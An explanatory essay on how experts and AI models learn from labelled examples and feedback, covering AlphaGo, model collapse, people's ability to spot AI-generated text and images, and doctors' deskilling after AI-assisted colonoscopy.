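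A model that judges ideas well may not produce good ones. Tong and colleagues used one of their trained judges to teach another model to propose research ideas. Other AI models preferred its ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. With an untrained judge as the teacher, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on the citation data. Nobody tested whether the ideas worked. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six other AI models with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same problems and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI ones furthest below the human papers on chance of success.

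### Go programs and practice

A program can practise Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, and find out whether it won. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo began by imitating people. One of its neural networks was trained on 30 million positions from human games to predict an expert's move. On new positions it was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. As in pretraining, the labels recorded what people had done, in this case experts, and did not show whether the moves were good.

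AlphaGo's network then played against earlier versions of itself. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made its moves in won games more likely and its moves in lost games less likely. This feedback is crude, because it discourages good moves in lost games and encourages bad moves in won games. Over many games, though, good moves appear more often in wins. After this training, the network won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people.

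A later version, AlphaGo Lee, defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which knew only the rules and started with random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A person who played five games a day for 50 years would play about 91,000.

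AlphaGo Zero got more precise feedback than a win or a loss. Before each move, it looked ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations. This search usually found a better move than the network first suggested. The program trained the network to suggest what the search had found and to predict the winner. The stronger network then guided a better search, which provided better corrections. The opponent was always about as strong as the program, which is similar to Ericsson's recommendation that learners practise tasks just beyond their reach.

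The 100–0 result doesn't show how much self-play alone contributed, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted experts' moves better, but the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. An imitator learns experts' mistakes along with their good moves. Human games did have an advantage in the original AlphaGo, where the network that imitated people guided the search better than the stronger self-play network did. The 2016 team attributed this to people considering a wider variety of promising moves.

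Even AlphaGo Zero played much worse without searching ahead. In a later version that played 29 million games over 40 days, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, and the network with search had 5,185. For comparison, a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75% of games.

### Training on one's own output

AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games because the rules of Go determined who had won. A language model that trains on its own text has no equivalent rules for judging that text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that repeating this process can make a model's text less and less varied, until it no longer resembles the original human text.

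*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, gets no 2s and then reweights the die to match those ten rolls. The new die can never show a 2. Any particular number has a 16% chance of being missing from the first ten rolls. Repeating the process can remove more numbers but never restore one.

Even a large sample is more likely to miss rare things than common ones. If something appears in one text out of 10,000, a sample of 10,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that learned to sex chicks only from its own generated pictures would probably lose the rare types first.

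Adding fresh human data in each round, or keeping the original data, can prevent the collapse, according to the studies summarised in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026). Severe collapse also depends on strong assumptions, and the effect may be weaker in realistic training, according to later analyses cited in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026).

Learning from one's own output can lead to improvement when an outside source corrects mistakes. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a system tried to work out the hidden mechanism that had generated some data. When it learned only from its own conclusions, its accuracy on outside data stayed at about 54%, although its conclusions agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted. When an independent check corrected it on randomly chosen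 cases, its accuracy reached 99%. When it could also choose which cases to check, its accuracy reached 100%, and it found the mechanism in about 5 rounds on average, compared with 7 when the cases were random. A clerk who sets a cut-off in the wrong place and is never told the right answers is in the same position as the system without checks.

### How far the comparison with experts holds

Each part of an expert's training has some counterpart in the training of AI models.

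| | Chick sexer | Pretraining | Reward model | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | About a million chicks a year | Trillions of words | Thousands to millions of compared pairs | Millions of its own games |
| Label | The chick's sex, from an expert's check or dissection | The next token in the text | The answer that people preferred | The winner under the rules |
| Who chooses the examples | The hatchery, in effect | The developers | The developers, sometimes using the model's mistakes | The program, by playing |
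| Practice | Sorting chicks, with some checks | A corrected guess at every token | A corrected judgement of every pair | Games against itself, with a search to correct each move |

The analogy between people and models is weakest on the number of examples. Johnston and colleagues' students made good progress on appendicitis with only 160 labelled images, whereas Tong and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of pairs to raise a model's accuracy by 13 points. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and the students had already spent about 20 years learning to see, while the model had already been pretrained. Training a model on labelled examples is also cheap. Gong and colleagues trained one of theirs for about $10 per field, whereas a person who spent a minute on each of the 4,479 management pitches would need 75 hours. An editor could do that, but the study didn't offer editors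 such a course, so we don't know from it whether they would have learned as much from the same labels.

In pretraining, the model also doesn't choose the text it sees, and no teacher chooses texts to correct its particular mistakes. An expert who practises deliberately spends most of the time on weaknesses, while a model in pretraining keeps getting examples it already predicts well, which produce little loss and so change it little. Developers can tolerate this waste because computers process text so quickly. The training of AlphaGo Zero and the Skywork reward models is closer to deliberate practice, since the learner's current ability influences what it sees next.

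Another difference is what the label measures. A chick's sex or a win at Go is what the learner is trying to get right, so more practice with these labels brings the learner closer to the goal. Votes, citations and journal tiers are only proxies for quality. With more examples, a model gets better at predicting the proxy, including the cases where it departs from quality. People can also learn from poor proxies, as the typhoid doctor did, but a model may learn from millions of these labels without ever encountering the quality they stand for.

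The people who supply the labels sometimes want different things. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between research proposals. Some had opposite preferences about the same pair, for example because one valued novelty and another broad usefulness. A single reward model would average these preferences, and more comparisons would only make the average more precise. The team instead adjusted a general model of researchers' preferences to each person, and 15 comparisons per researcher were enough to capture sharply different tastes.

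## Telling machine-made text and images from human ones

Like passport officers, readers of AI-generated text see many examples but seldom learn whether they judged them correctly, whereas language models are corrected at every word during training. A reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote an article will probably never find out. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being machine-written, leaves open whether the reviewers recognised AI text or only thought they had.

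Most internet users have now seen a lot of AI-generated text and images, usually unlabelled. If exposure alone were enough, ordinary readers should have become good at recognising them.

### Ordinary readers

Most readers do little better than guess when telling machine-made text from human text. The study of Amazon reviews cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged texts such as job applications and dating profiles and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged texts from ten genres, half of them written by language models, and were right about 59% of the time. Each person judged about 43 texts, and the effect of practice was 0.1% to 0.2%, which the researchers call practically negligible. Two automatic detectors reached 88% on the same texts.

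Repetition can also change people's answers without improving their judgement. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants read news texts by people and by six language models, and could not reliably identify any model's output. Their accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts, which the researchers interpret as learning. After about 30 texts it fell, and participants increasingly answered "fake", probably because they were tired. Carragher and Hancock's participants similarly drifted towards one answer when they judged the same faces repeatedly.

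Teachers aren't much better, though they have more reason than most to look closely. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts resembling German theses. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 36% of the human ones. At these rates, a lecturer reading 100 essays, ten of them written by AI, would flag about six of the AI essays and 32 of the human ones, so 85% of the flagged essays would be human-written.

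The task gets harder when people and machines write together. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* describes a test with five categories, ranging from purely human text, through light and heavy editing by AI, to text written entirely by AI. Human raters chose the right category 19% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Five people who work with AI text

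A few people are far better than most at telling machine-made text from human text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers, all native English speakers, to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as The New York Times and National Geographic, and a language model wrote the other half from the titles and subtitles of those articles. For each article, the freelancers decided whether a person or a model had written it, highlighted the clues and explained their decision in a paragraph. Nobody told them which answers were right.

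Five freelancers read the first 60 articles. Four of them never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four felt confident but did barely better than guessing, flagging 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-generated. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, got almost everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with a background similar to the fifth's, and all four did about as well. Together, these five experts flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 3.3% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.3, compared with 0.1 for the first four freelancers.

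The experts then read four more batches of 60 articles, most of which the researchers designed to be harder. One batch used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a different company's model. Another used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an extra round of paraphrasing. The last two used o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study, and in the final batch the researchers gave it instructions for evading detection. The table shows the percentage of AI articles that each expert flagged.

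| Source of the AI articles | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 97 | 87 | 90 | 93 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 80 | 100 | 97 | 93 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 | 87 | 93 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| o1-pro | 97 | 90 | 17 | 100 | 93 | 97 |
| o1-pro, evading detection | 90 | 87 | 0 | 100 | 93 | 100 |

The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, but individual experts were wrong about 28 on average, with totals ranging from 12 to 64. If five people are each right 91% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be wrong on about 0.7% of articles, or two in 300. A teacher who judges essays alone has no other votes to correct their mistakes.

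The sample of nine people is tiny, and the researchers identified the first expert by a high score. But they chose the other four experts for their background. If one person in five had this skill regardless of background, all four would have it about once in 600 tries. Background therefore probably matters, but it includes writing and editing as well as experience with AI, and people who write and edit a lot may read more closely than others. The study had no group of professional editors who avoided AI, so it can't separate the two explanations.

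Besides seeing many examples, the experts also had correct labels and a reason to look closely. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows that a machine wrote it, so every draft comes with a correct label. Editing the draft then means repeatedly finding and fixing what is wrong with it. Tanaka and colleagues' students likewise improved most on the birds whose labels made them look closely. The freelancers who used AI only for other tasks also knew what they were reading, but they had less reason to study how the sentences were put together.

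The experts could explain much of what they saw, as Ericsson would expect. They looked for words that AI models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists repeat "says", while the models use alternatives. The other freelancers treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but people made more mistakes.

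Russell and colleagues compiled the experts' explanations into a guide and gave it to GPT-4o. GPT-4o flagged 57% of the plain o1-pro articles without the guide and 80% with it. For articles that o1-pro wrote to evade detection, the rate fell from 7% to 3%. Four of the five experts each caught at least 87% of these evasive articles. Either GPT-4o couldn't apply the guide well, or the experts used cues they hadn't written down.

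Other evidence also suggests that some readers are skilled at this. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) looked for the upper limit of human accuracy, and its 19 annotators averaged 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* cites a study in which experienced members of journal editorial boards struggled to recognise AI-written papers, though those who had used language models were more accurate. That result fits Russell's, but both studies compare people who chose whether to use AI.

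### Corrections for Czech readers

*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels help ordinary readers, using 254 native speakers of Czech. GPT-4o continued human texts from their first 500 words, in the same style. Participants saw about 100 words of the AI continuation next to about 100 words of the real one and chose which was human. Each participant judged 17 pairs, drawn from many genres. A randomly assigned half learned after every pair whether they had been right and which text was which, while the others learned their results only at the end.

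| | Feedback after every pair | Feedback only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged correctly | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| Change during the session | Odds of a right answer rose about 5% per pair | No reliable change |
| Answers given with full confidence | Mostly right | Wrong more than half the time |
| Link between frequency of AI use and accuracy | None detected | None detected |

An increase of 5% in the odds of a correct answer with each pair would more than double those odds by the 17th pair, taking someone from 55% correct to about 74%. This is a smoothed estimate, and the actual averages moved up and down a lot from one pair to the next.

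These percentages also look better than they would if people had judged one text at a time. With two texts, a reader only has to decide which seems more human. On the bell-curve assumption behind d′, the formulas are:

share correct with pairs = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

share correct with single texts = Φ(d′ ÷ 2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The first formula has √2 because the difference between two impressions varies more than either impression alone. The second assumes that the reader doesn't lean towards either answer. A score of 65.1% on pairs implies a d′ of 0.55, which would give about 61% on single texts. The other group's 55.4% on pairs would become 54% on single texts. Feedback therefore brought the Czech readers roughly to the 59% that Kalashnikova and colleagues measured with single texts. The comparison is loose because the studies differed in language, genre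 and models.

Participants in the experiment tended to assume that the easier text to read was the human one, but they found the AI text easier in about 70% of pairs, so someone who always followed this rule would be right about 30% of the time. Readers without feedback relied on it much more than readers with feedback did. They also expected AI text to be static and formal, and did well mainly when it was. Readers of poetry may make a similar mistake. According to the study of Amazon reviews, they were right about whether a poem was by a human or an AI only 46.6% of the time, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

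Several people in the group without feedback were consistently wrong. This takes some ability to tell the texts apart, because a person who notices no difference will be right about half the time. These people seem to have had the labels reversed, which a few corrections could fix, and this may be why 17 pairs could help so much. The feedback group had no such people, and Milička and colleagues presume that corrections made them give up their bad strategies early.

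Milička and colleagues conclude that everyday use of AI does not in itself teach people to recognise its writing. This does not necessarily contradict Russell and colleagues, because the Czech participants said only how often they used AI, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day would count as a heavy user. The results could also differ because Russell's freelancers read whole articles, which contain more clues than the 100-word texts in the Czech study, and because the Czech participants were mostly young students or graduates, whose experience with AI may not have varied as much.

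Nobody tested the Czech readers later or on a different model. GPT-4o wrote all the AI texts from the same instruction, with a setting that makes its output as predictable as possible, so the readers may have learned to recognise only one model's style under those conditions. Russell's experts faced three models and two kinds of disguise.

### Hints, pictures and ten corrections

Images allow a more direct comparison between feedback and instruction. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) recruited 1,200 Americans (1,112 after exclusions) and randomly assigned them to one of five short courses or to no course.

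In one experiment, the first group read five hints about common errors in AI images, such as merged fingers, glossy skin and impossible reflections. A second group read the same hints next to pictures that showed each error. A third played a game of clicking on the errors. A fourth got no hints, but judged ten images, five of them fake, and learned after each one whether they were right. The last group read a short explanation of how image generators work. Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them fake, and another 15 two weeks later. The researchers later repeated the whole experiment with 600 people.

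| Course | Fakes spotted | Real photos accepted | Fakes spotted after two weeks | Fakes spotted, repeat study | Fakes spotted after two weeks, repeat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 64% | 68% | 69% |
| Written hints | 69% | 83% | 68% | 80% | 76% |
| Hints with pictures | 74% | 80% | 68% | 81% | 78% |
| Game | 66% | 81% | 62% | 78% | 75% |
| Ten images with feedback | 60% | 84% | 64% | 69% | 75% |
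| How generators work | 64% | 84% | 64% | 72% | 69% |

Hints with pictures added 13 points in both studies, and written hints added 7.5 and 11. The course of ten images with feedback produced no detectable gain. People who took it still rated their own ability at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 68 for people who took no course, though that difference could be due to chance.

Some of the 13 points in the first study came from people being more suspicious of all the images, since those who had seen the illustrated hints also accepted four points fewer of the real photographs. Their d′, calculated from the averages, was 1.49, compared with 1.28 without a course. For someone who doesn't lean towards either answer, that is a rise in accuracy from 74% to 77%. In the repeat study, people who saw the illustrated hints accepted as many real photographs as the control group, and d′ rose from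 1.45 to 1.84, equivalent to a rise in accuracy from 77% to 82%.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their courses did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their statistical test was inconclusive for most of the courses. In the repeat study, people who had played the game accepted 75% of the real photographs as real, while the control group accepted 83%.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. After two weeks, the group with illustrated hints was five points ahead of the control group in the first study, which could be due to chance, and nine points ahead in the repeat study, which was statistically significant. The repeat study is more trustworthy because the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, but it was also smaller. Some of the effect probably lasts at least two weeks.

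### Why feedback helped with the texts and not the images

Feedback after every judgement raised accuracy by ten points in the Czech experiment but did not raise it in the American one, though the two experiments differ in more than their subject.

| | Czech texts | American images |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | A human and an AI text side by side | One image at a time |
| Labelled examples | 34 texts in 17 pairs | 10 images |
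| Source of the AI examples | One model, one instruction | Mostly images made to show a particular error |
| How the researchers measured the gain | Accuracy during the training | Accuracy on other images after the training |

A pair of examples gives the reader more to learn from than a single one. The Czech texts in each pair continued the same original, so their subject and style were roughly the same, and much of the remaining difference came from whether a person or a machine had written them. Both texts were still on the screen when readers learned which was which, so they could compare them. Jacoby and colleagues' comparison training for skin lesions worked in a similar way. Someone told that a single picture is fake has no real version to compare it with.

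The people judging images also got very few corrections. Without a course, people missed 39% of fakes and rejected 16% of real photographs. If the ten training images were as hard as the test images, a learner would have been wrong about fewer than three of them, while the average Czech reader in the feedback group made about six mistakes. Geissler and colleagues note that the training fakes may have been more obvious than fakes in the real world, which would mean even fewer mistakes for learners judging images.

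Even when learners got a correction, it didn't show what was wrong with the picture. In one fake, a man brushed his teeth while his reflection held the brush in the wrong hand. Someone who missed this and then read that the image was fake might blame the lighting or the man's skin. The illustrated hints used the same fake images but explained the error in each. Johnston and colleagues' students had the same problem when trying to identify appendicitis, and they learned much more when an arrow showed them where to look.

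The Czech readers needed less help of this kind because many of them were already using a helpful cue, readability, but the wrong way round. Telling people only that an answer is wrong is enough to reverse a rule, but it doesn't help much if they have no rule or have never noticed the flaw.

More feedback might help people recognise AI-generated images, but perhaps not by much. Geissler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people judged 128 images with feedback and got better at recognising AI-generated faces, though their accuracy stayed close to chance. With text, Milička and colleagues mention that Jakesch and colleagues tried immediate feedback in their work on AI-written profiles and saw no improvement.

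The way learning was measured also favours the Czech experiment. Readers' scores there included the pairs they learned from, and the test ended when the feedback did. Geissler's participants had to apply what they had learned to images from several sources, without further help. The gap between the two experiments might have been smaller if the Czech readers had also been tested on a second model's text after their 17 pairs.

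Examples also helped more than instructions in an older study of text. Milička and colleagues report that Clark and colleagues prepared readers in one of three ways: with advice about which cues to trust, with labelled examples and an explanation, or with a labelled pair to compare. Accuracy rose after all three, but the rise was statistically significant only for the training with examples. According to the study of Amazon reviews, the training raised accuracy to only about 55%.

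### Thirty minutes with an expert

Intelligence analysts judge whether images are authentic, and their mistakes can reach senior officials. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 analysts working for the US government a 30-minute talk. An expert showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, pointed out typical flaws and paused to let them practise. The analysts judged 40 images before the talk and 40 others after it, without feedback.

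Before the talk, the analysts were right 72% of the time. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection the images came from, so the analysts' work had not given them an obvious advantage. Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 points overall and by 14 points on real images, with only a small and uncertain gain on AI images, but these figures appear to measure something else.

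The researchers split the images into two sets. Half the analysts judged set A before the talk and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. The next table shows the percentage-point change in each group's accuracy, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Images | Group that judged set A first | Group that judged set B first | Difference between the groups | Average of the groups |
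|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +1 | +10 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Real | −4 | +10 | 14 | 3 |
| AI-generated | +6 | +10 | 4 | 8 |

The reported gains are differences between two groups that had the same training, so they can't show its effect. They show that set A was easier, because the analysts who moved from B to A gained more than those who moved from A to B. Averaging the two groups' gains cancels out the difference in difficulty and puts the benefit of the training at about 5.5 points. Most of that benefit came from AI images, the opposite of what the researchers concluded.

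Other numbers in the paper support the smaller figure. For portraits, the researchers report a gain of 39.8 points from a starting accuracy of 69.3%, which would put the analysts at an impossible 109%. They also calculate that, averaged across the groups, d′ rose by 0.36 and answers shifted slightly towards "AI-generated". This fits a gain that came mainly from identifying more AI images.

The training still seems to have worked. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, similar to the gain from Geissler's illustrated hints in the repeat study, and they did not become worse at recognising real photographs. Analysts with no experience in digital forensics gained about nine points, and those with more than a year of it gained two, although each group had only about ten people. The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from practice on the first 40 images. That seems unlikely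 to explain much of it, because Geissler's control group did not reliably improve between its two tests.

Other courses on AI images have made people suspicious of real ones. Kamali and colleagues describe how Chen and colleagues taught people to recognise AI-generated faces, which raised accuracy on the fakes by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Geissler and colleagues report that Chen attributed the fall to the lack of real faces in the training. The analysts' course included seven real photographs with ordinary flaws, such as compression marks, to teach them that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake. This may be why the analysts did not lose accuracy on real images, as people often do in courses that show them little but the target.

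In a 2025 experiment, Gray and colleagues trained super-recognisers on the flaws in AI-generated faces. According to Kamali and colleagues, the result was better detection of fakes but lower accuracy on real faces. They also cite the experiment as evidence that talent or professional experience with faces does not guarantee an advantage on the newest fakes. Super-recognisers are good at telling people apart, but that may not be the skill needed to judge whether a realistic face belongs to a real person.

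### How long the cues last

A chick sexer's knowledge stays useful because chicks don't change, but developers keep releasing models that make different mistakes. In the study by Clark and colleagues, readers were right 58% of the time about text from GPT-2 but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, about text from its successor, GPT-3.

The useful cues have also changed. *Real or Fake Text?* (Fischler, 2023) describes an online game from the University of Pennsylvania in which each passage began with human writing and switched to machine-generated text. Players marked where they thought the switch happened, identified the errors that gave it away, and received a score. The researchers found that people could learn to recognise the machine's mistakes in common sense, relevance and logic. Two years later, Russell's experts relied mostly on overused words and predictable structure.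 When they read o1-pro's articles, they began to comment more on what made a text sound human.

Some people's skills go out of date much faster than others'. Expert 3 had caught every article by Claude but missed 25 of the 30 by o1-pro, having relied heavily on informality as a sign of a human author. Expert 2, who had never used Claude and depended more than the others on a mental list of AI vocabulary, flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch as AI-written, after flagging none in the GPT-4o batch. The other three experts had no such trouble with o1-pro, although none of the five had seen a model of its kind before. They probably used a wider range of cues, so losing one mattered less.

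Publishing a cue can make it stop working sooner, because anyone can tell a model to avoid it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* found that human writing was more concrete, more varied and more sensitive to culture than machine writing. Explaining these differences in the models' instructions partly closed the gap in more than half the cases.

Recent results for images vary too much to show a trend. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people on real portraits and on portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 generated in July 2025. On average, people were right 85.2% of the time. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on pictures of men and women from Midjourney v7, another image generator. They were right 54% of the time and improved little when they tried again.

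How the researchers chose the images probably explains much of this difference. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic result, as someone trying to deceive people would. Kim and Kim's participants often said the AI portraits looked like paintings, and those who relied on texture or this painted look did somewhat better. Also, two-thirds of the portraits in their collection were AI-generated, so a participant who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67%.

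Kim and Kim also found that people who reported more exposure to AI content were more accurate, though the correlation was only .25 among phone users and .13 among computer users. Participants got feedback on only four practice images, so they must have gained most of their skill before the test. Age accounts for part of the correlation, since older people did worse and reported less exposure. The correlation is still the best sign in these image studies that ordinary exposure teaches people something, perhaps because people often know that a picture is AI-generated when they or their friends made it.

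The image generators in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and o1-pro, the newest model that Russell's experts faced, came out in December 2024. The analysts took their course in 2024, on images from that time. None of these results shows that the same training would work on the models of late 2026. Outdated cues can also mislead people. Geissler's first hint is to look for extra or merged fingers, and someone who sees normal hands in a newer fake may trust the picture more than if they had never read the hint.

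## Players and doctors who learn from a machine's answers

People who try to recognise AI-generated images rarely find out whether they were right. In some other fields, an AI system can give people an answer at once, and it is usually correct. A Go player can check every move of a lost game against a program stronger than any professional. When a doctor examines a patient's bowel, software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as they appear. Professional Go players seem to have learned a lot from such answers, while some doctors may have become worse at working without them.

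### Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied the first 60 moves of professional Go games from 1950 to 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all. They scored each move with KataGo, a program that plays better than any person. KataGo picked its own best move in the same position, then estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. With those chances as percentages, the score is:

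quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would have given the player a 52% chance of winning and the player's own move gave 49%, the move scores 97.

The scores hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other superhuman programs followed in 2017. Most kinds of move scored about 0.6 points higher than before. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains add up to about 18 points. By KataGo's estimates, after 60 moves a player at the later standard would have roughly a 68% chance of beating a player at the earlier one.

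Players also left familiar sequences sooner. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that made the game different from every earlier one in their records. After 2016 these moves began to come earlier, although they should come later as the records grow. Before the programs arrived, the new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, and afterwards only 0.09 points lower. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore, but acknowledge that they haven't shown the novelty caused the improvement.

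Three tests together make it unlikely that memorising the programs' moves explains all of the players' improvement. First, about 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, and when the researchers left those out, the remaining moves still improved after 2016. This test is imperfect, because a remaining move may be a program's second choice, which a player could also have memorised. Second, players improved on moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had departed from every recorded sequence by move 21. Third, their replies got better even when the opponent had just made a move that KataGo would not have chosen.

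A stronger new generation of players can't explain the improvement either, because the analysis allowed for differences between individuals. But the programs reached the whole profession at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 749,190 moves and also found better play after a superhuman program became public. The gains were largest early in the game, and players' moves came closer to the program's suggestions.

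### Seeing the moves and seeing the scores

The programs arrived in two stages, which gives some evidence about what players learned from. AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves it made. Leela Zero, a free program released in October 2017, let players see several possible moves in a position, the chance of winning after each, and the likely continuation.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, compared the two stages using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. From 2014 to 2020, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Players barely narrowed this gap in the 19 months when they could see only AlphaGo's moves. They narrowed it much faster once they had Leela Zero, but only in each player's first 50 or so moves. Later in the game, positions vary so much that players may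 have found little they could reuse.

South Korea's military service provided a comparison group. Men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and players who were serving when the programs came out had no access to them. Only players with access improved after Leela Zero's release. Soldiers presumably also had less time for Go, so the programs may not account for the whole difference.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning and not just its actions. But a winning chance is a score that doesn't explain why a move is good. Leela Zero also let players enter positions from their own games and see how much their moves had lowered their winning chances. AlphaGo's games gave them excellent examples but no feedback on their own judgement. The timing fits the view that feedback mattered, although by then players had also had 19 more months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas.

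### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs' scores meant. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for sets of weights for these numbers that gave higher totals to the lines of play AlphaZero preferred than to those it rejected. Each set of weights was a candidate concept, even if nobody had a name for it. The researchers kept only concepts that another AI system could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games, then picked chess positions that illustrated each one well.

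Four top grandmasters chose moves in some of these positions, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better after seeing the solutions. They had no written explanation of the concepts, so they had to infer them from a few solved examples.

The evidence is encouraging but thin, because the study had only four players and no group that practised on similar positions without AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the gain could have come from the players getting used to this kind of puzzle. Choosing AlphaZero's move in a position selected to illustrate one idea is also easier than noticing during a tournament game that the idea applies.

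### Colonoscopies on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the large bowel with a flexible camera, mainly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems for colonoscopy mark possible growths on the screen. The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Unlike the true positive rate in the mammography studies, this rate depends on how many patients have adenomas, because nobody knows how many the endoscopist missed.

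Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience. The researchers compared roughly three months before the system arrived with three months after it, leaving out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place.

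| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the endoscopists found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients than before it was introduced. Even with it, they did no better than before. This could mean that trials of AI in colonoscopy exaggerate its benefit by comparing doctors using AI with doctors whom AI has already made less attentive.

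The fall might have other causes, since nobody assigned patients at random to the periods before and after AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they could not adjust for everything. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried.

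The variation in the results also suggests that some of the fall was chance. The clinic with the highest rate at the start, 39.7%, had the largest fall, of 12.1 percentage points. The five female endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. When a small group starts with an unusually high rate, part of that is often luck, and the rate tends to drop in the next period whatever happens in between. But the rate fell in all four clinics and for most of the endoscopists with enough cases to compare.

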